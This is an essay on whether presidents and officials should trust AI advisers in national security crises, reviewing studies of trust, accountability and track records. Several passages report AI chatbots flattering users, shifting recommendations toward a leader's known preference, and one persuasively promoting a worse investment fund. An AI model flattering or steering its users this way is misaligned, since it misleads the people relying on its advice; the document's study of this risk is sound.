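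People seem able to notice flattery from an AI, but noticing it may not make them trust the AI less. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a charitable donation with a chatbot or another person, or decided without advice. Participants rated the chatbots as more sycophantic than the human advisers, but also as more rational, trustworthy and convincing. The chatbots shared more facts and justified their recommendations more often.

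Participants' donation decisions did not differ between the three groups, so the higher trust in the chatbot did not lead to greater reliance on it. People may have settled views about charity that are hard for any adviser to change, whereas a president facing an unfamiliar crisis may have no settled view.

A leader's staff could test an AI adviser for flattery before a crisis by giving it the same intelligence twice, once with a note saying the leader favours a blockade and once with one saying the leader opposes it. If the recommendation changes with the note, the leader should keep such preferences out of questions to the AI. This test would be much harder to run on a foreign minister, who would remember the first version.

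### What officers and officials trust

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) tested which features of an AI make senior American officers trust it. In October 2023, officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges read nine descriptions of a large war in which the US Army used a new AI-enabled technology against a powerful enemy. Each description randomly varied nine features, including the AI's accuracy, its purpose, how much control people had over it and how many civilians died. Officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to run from 0 to 1. Figures marked "about" in the table come from adding or subtracting the feature's estimated effect.

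| Feature | Lower trust | Higher trust |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Moderate: 0.59 | Maximum: 0.70 |
| Control | Fully autonomous: 0.59 | Shared with people: 0.68 |
| Purpose | Strikes: about 0.61 | Gathering intelligence: 0.68 |
| Regulation | None: about 0.58 | International: 0.67 |
| Civilian deaths | Most: 0.47 | Fewest: about 0.78 |

Officers cared about oversight almost as much as precision. Lushenko emphasises international regulation, but American regulation produced nearly the same level of trust (0.66), so the officers may just have wanted somebody to supervise the AI. Trust did not clearly depend on whether the technology operated on land, in the air or in space, or on whether China and Russia had also adopted it.

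Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect on the officers' ratings, which makes the results harder to apply to advice. A president has to decide whether to believe an AI before knowing how many people will die. The officers read about the outcome before giving their ratings, so the ratings partly measure approval of what happened. The scenarios also described military technology in use, not an AI adviser in a meeting. Lushenko argues that officers probably use similar criteria in both settings, but acknowledges that the survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

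Christopher Whyte came closer to those conditions in *Bolts from the blue*, which reports two large experimental simulations with military and policy professionals. Some participants handled a crisis without AI, some had AI to support their decisions, and some handled one in which the AI had authority to make decisions itself. According to a summary by the VCU Wilder School, where Whyte teaches, the last group hesitated, felt more uncertain and asked for more intelligence, while participants with AI only as a tactical aid behaved much like people in a traditional crisis.

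This fits the officers' dislike of full autonomy, and suggests that an AI's formal role may affect leaders more than its presence does. It also qualifies the finding from the Taiwan workshop, where experts became cautious about an AI that could only advise. That AI proposed whole courses of military action, which is a bigger role than that of a tactical aid. Hesitation is also not always a sign of distrust in the AI. Asking for more intelligence is sensible if it can arrive in time, but dangerous if the opponent acts first.

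*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader survey of 111 American practitioners, conducted between April and July 2026. Most (87%) had worked in government, typically for ten years. Asked which parts of national security could benefit most from AI, 73% chose intelligence analysis and early warning. But 62% listed AI speeding up decisions beyond what human commanders can handle among their top three military concerns, and 96% said only people should decide to use nuclear weapons.

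About half of respondents (51%) also saw AI-enabled information operations as a high or critical threat to national leaders' decisions. An AI adviser that reads intelligence reports could pass on a fabrication in a well-written summary, leaving the president further from the original evidence.

The survey may exaggerate these worries. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited people through professional networks, so people already concerned about AI may have been more likely to take part. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI, supported the work. General opinions about AI also don't show how far an official would follow a particular recommendation. In its January 2026 strategy, the Pentagon judged moving too slowly to be riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI, so officials may have to work with these systems whatever they think of them.

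### Does a crisis make people listen more?

High stakes can make people less willing to consult an AI. In one experiment reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants asked for AI advice much less often when money depended on their answers. They also became more willing to admit they did not know.

In the next experiment, 853 people could not choose whether to receive the advice. Offering money made people more accurate only if they had AI advice, which suggests that they examined the advice more carefully. But AI advice made people less willing to say "I don't know", even when it was wrong, and the money did not clearly weaken this effect.

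That is worrying for a national security council, where "I don't know" is often a reason to send another reconnaissance flight or wait for an ambassador's report. Whyte's participants asked for more intelligence when an AI had authority, but people who received AI advice in these experiments became less willing to leave a question open. People may be alarmed into looking for more evidence when an AI makes the decisions, but feel they already have enough when it gives them a plausible answer. None of the published experiments described here directly compared these two reactions in the same task.

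Pressure could also improve how people use AI advice. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) treats it as a possible way to get people to accept the advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Accuracy improved when money was at stake, which gives this idea some support. But a small payment puts people under far less pressure than the fear of starting a war, and it doesn't shorten the time they have to check the advice.

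High stakes might lead leaders to consult the AI less often, but time pressure might lead them to follow it more closely when they do, because they have not had time to form a view of their own. Suppose officials normally consult an AI on 60% of questions and give its advice a weight of 0.3, but in a crisis they consult it on 30% and give its advice a weight of 0.6. The average weight across all questions is 0.18 in both cases, so a researcher who looked only at the average would miss that officials in the crisis consulted the AI half as often and gave its advice twice as much weight when they did.

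A direct test of how a crisis affects trust in AI advice would separately vary the deadline, the stakes and the label on the advice (AI or human expert). It would also record what officials thought beforehand and whether they chose to hear the advice. Without this information, researchers can't tell whether officials in a crisis distrust the AI or just don't have time to consult it.

Even that test would miss some of an AI's influence. *GenAI and synthetic foresight at the brink* (2026) argues that generative AI could transform how leaders imagine the future. If an AI writes the three scenarios that a council discusses, it has affected the decision even if everyone ignores its recommendation. *Emerging technologies and the future of strategic stability* raises the related concern that new technologies may disrupt officials' routines in the middle of a crisis or make leaders overconfident.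 A government could reduce both risks by asking people to write their own scenarios first and by not introducing a new system once a crisis has begun.

### Questioning, blaming and dismissing an adviser

A president can ask a human adviser to defend a recommendation, and can blame and replace the adviser if it goes wrong. These powers affect how credible the advice is, even if the human and the AI are equally accurate.

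Consider an adviser who would lose their job for recommending a disastrous strike. If a wrong recommendation would cost the adviser four times as much as a right one would gain, and saying nothing costs nothing, it is worth speaking up only when the adviser is confident enough:

minimum confidence = cost of being wrong ÷ (cost of being wrong + gain from being right)

The threshold here is 4 ÷ 5, or 80%. A president who knows what the adviser stands to lose can infer from a recommendation to strike that the adviser is at least 80% sure. An AI has no career to lose, so the president can't infer the same from its recommendation and needs separate evidence that its stated confidence is calibrated.

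Accountability can also make human advice worse. The same adviser would stay silent when 75% sure, even though the president might very much want to hear that view. And if disagreeing with the president is more likely to end an adviser's career than being wrong, the threat of dismissal encourages the flattery that Yarhi-Milo fears from AI. An AI that doesn't care about keeping its job could be more candid, provided that its developers have not trained it to please.

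A president can now easily question an AI at any hour without causing offence, but a fluent defence is weak evidence that a recommendation is right. The chatbot that promoted the worse investment fund did so successfully. Human advisers can mislead too, but a president who has worked with one for years may know when that person is bluffing. Others in the meeting can also question the adviser and remember what was said. If the president consults an AI in private, other officials may have no chance to challenge its advice.

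People seem to shift blame to an AI adviser almost as easily as to a human one. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), people rated how much responsibility lay with the adviser when somebody acted generously or selfishly after receiving advice.

| Decision maker followed advice to act | Human adviser | AI adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Generously | 37.5 | 35.0 |
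| Selfishly | 37.8 | 35.7 |

The differences were statistically significant but tiny, about a tenth of the typical spread in people's scores. When the decision maker rejected the advice, whether the adviser was human made no measurable difference. These were judgments about personal behaviour, and voters might be harsher on a prime minister who blamed a computer for a war. Lushenko suggests that leaders who acted on an AI's recommendation and lost could be censured or removed. He also thinks congressional approval for military AI may increase officers' trust, partly because it would protect commanders from blame.

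Even if an AI can't be punished, a government can hold responsible the people who approved its sources, tested it and decided which questions it could answer. In the UAE, Sultan AlRaeesi, one of the experts WAM interviewed, called for clear rules on transparency, validation and accountability. A named official who has to explain the AI's mistakes would have a reason to look for them in advance, but also a reason to hide them, so someone else should keep the record of them.

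### Judging an adviser by a handful of crises

Hurricane forecasters could compare an AI's forecasts with the weather every few hours, but a government may face only a few grave crises in a decade. Suppose an AI gave the right advice in every crisis so far. Statisticians commonly test such a record by calculating the lowest accuracy that would still give at least a 5% chance of producing it.

| Crises, all with the right advice | Lowest accuracy not ruled out |
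|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |

An adviser that is usually wrong could therefore still be right three times out of three. No president will see 29 comparable crises, and the AI would probably go through many versions in that time. The table also applies only if people can agree on what the right advice was, which is hard when acting on the advice may have changed the outcome.

Few human advisers have handled more than a crisis or two either, so leaders usually judge them on other evidence, such as their careers, how they reason and how they have dealt with smaller problems. Some of this evidence is a poor guide to the accuracy of their advice, but it gives a familiar general an advantage over an AI system introduced last year.

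Past crises are a flawed test of an AI adviser, because a model trained on histories of the Cuban missile crisis might give good advice from memory of how it ended. Fictional crises avoid this problem, but the organisers have to decide what would have happened, and their assumptions may be wrong in the same way as the AI's. Short-term forecasts of real events, such as whether a fleet will leave port by Friday, might be better evidence. An AI could make hundreds of these a year, and officials could score them alongside forecasts by human analysts. A good record would justify more trust in the AI's assessment of an opponent, though deciding how to respond takes more than forecasting.

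Exercises would still help leaders learn to use the AI. Chivvis and Kavanagh recommend hands-on training so that officials know where a system works well and where it fails before they need it. Whyte is less hopeful about familiarity alone, because people in a crisis are also unsure who is in command and who is morally responsible when an AI is involved. An exercise could reduce some of that uncertainty by making leaders practise overruling the AI, following it against a trusted colleague's advice, and explaining either choice afterwards.

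The UAE's system advises on ordinary cabinet business, so it could build a record much faster than an AI reserved for emergencies. Ministers will be able to check whether a policy cost what the system predicted. But they should be careful about extending trust earned this way to a war or a financial panic, because skill at estimating the effects of new rules for driverless cars is little evidence that an AI can tell a bluff from a threat.
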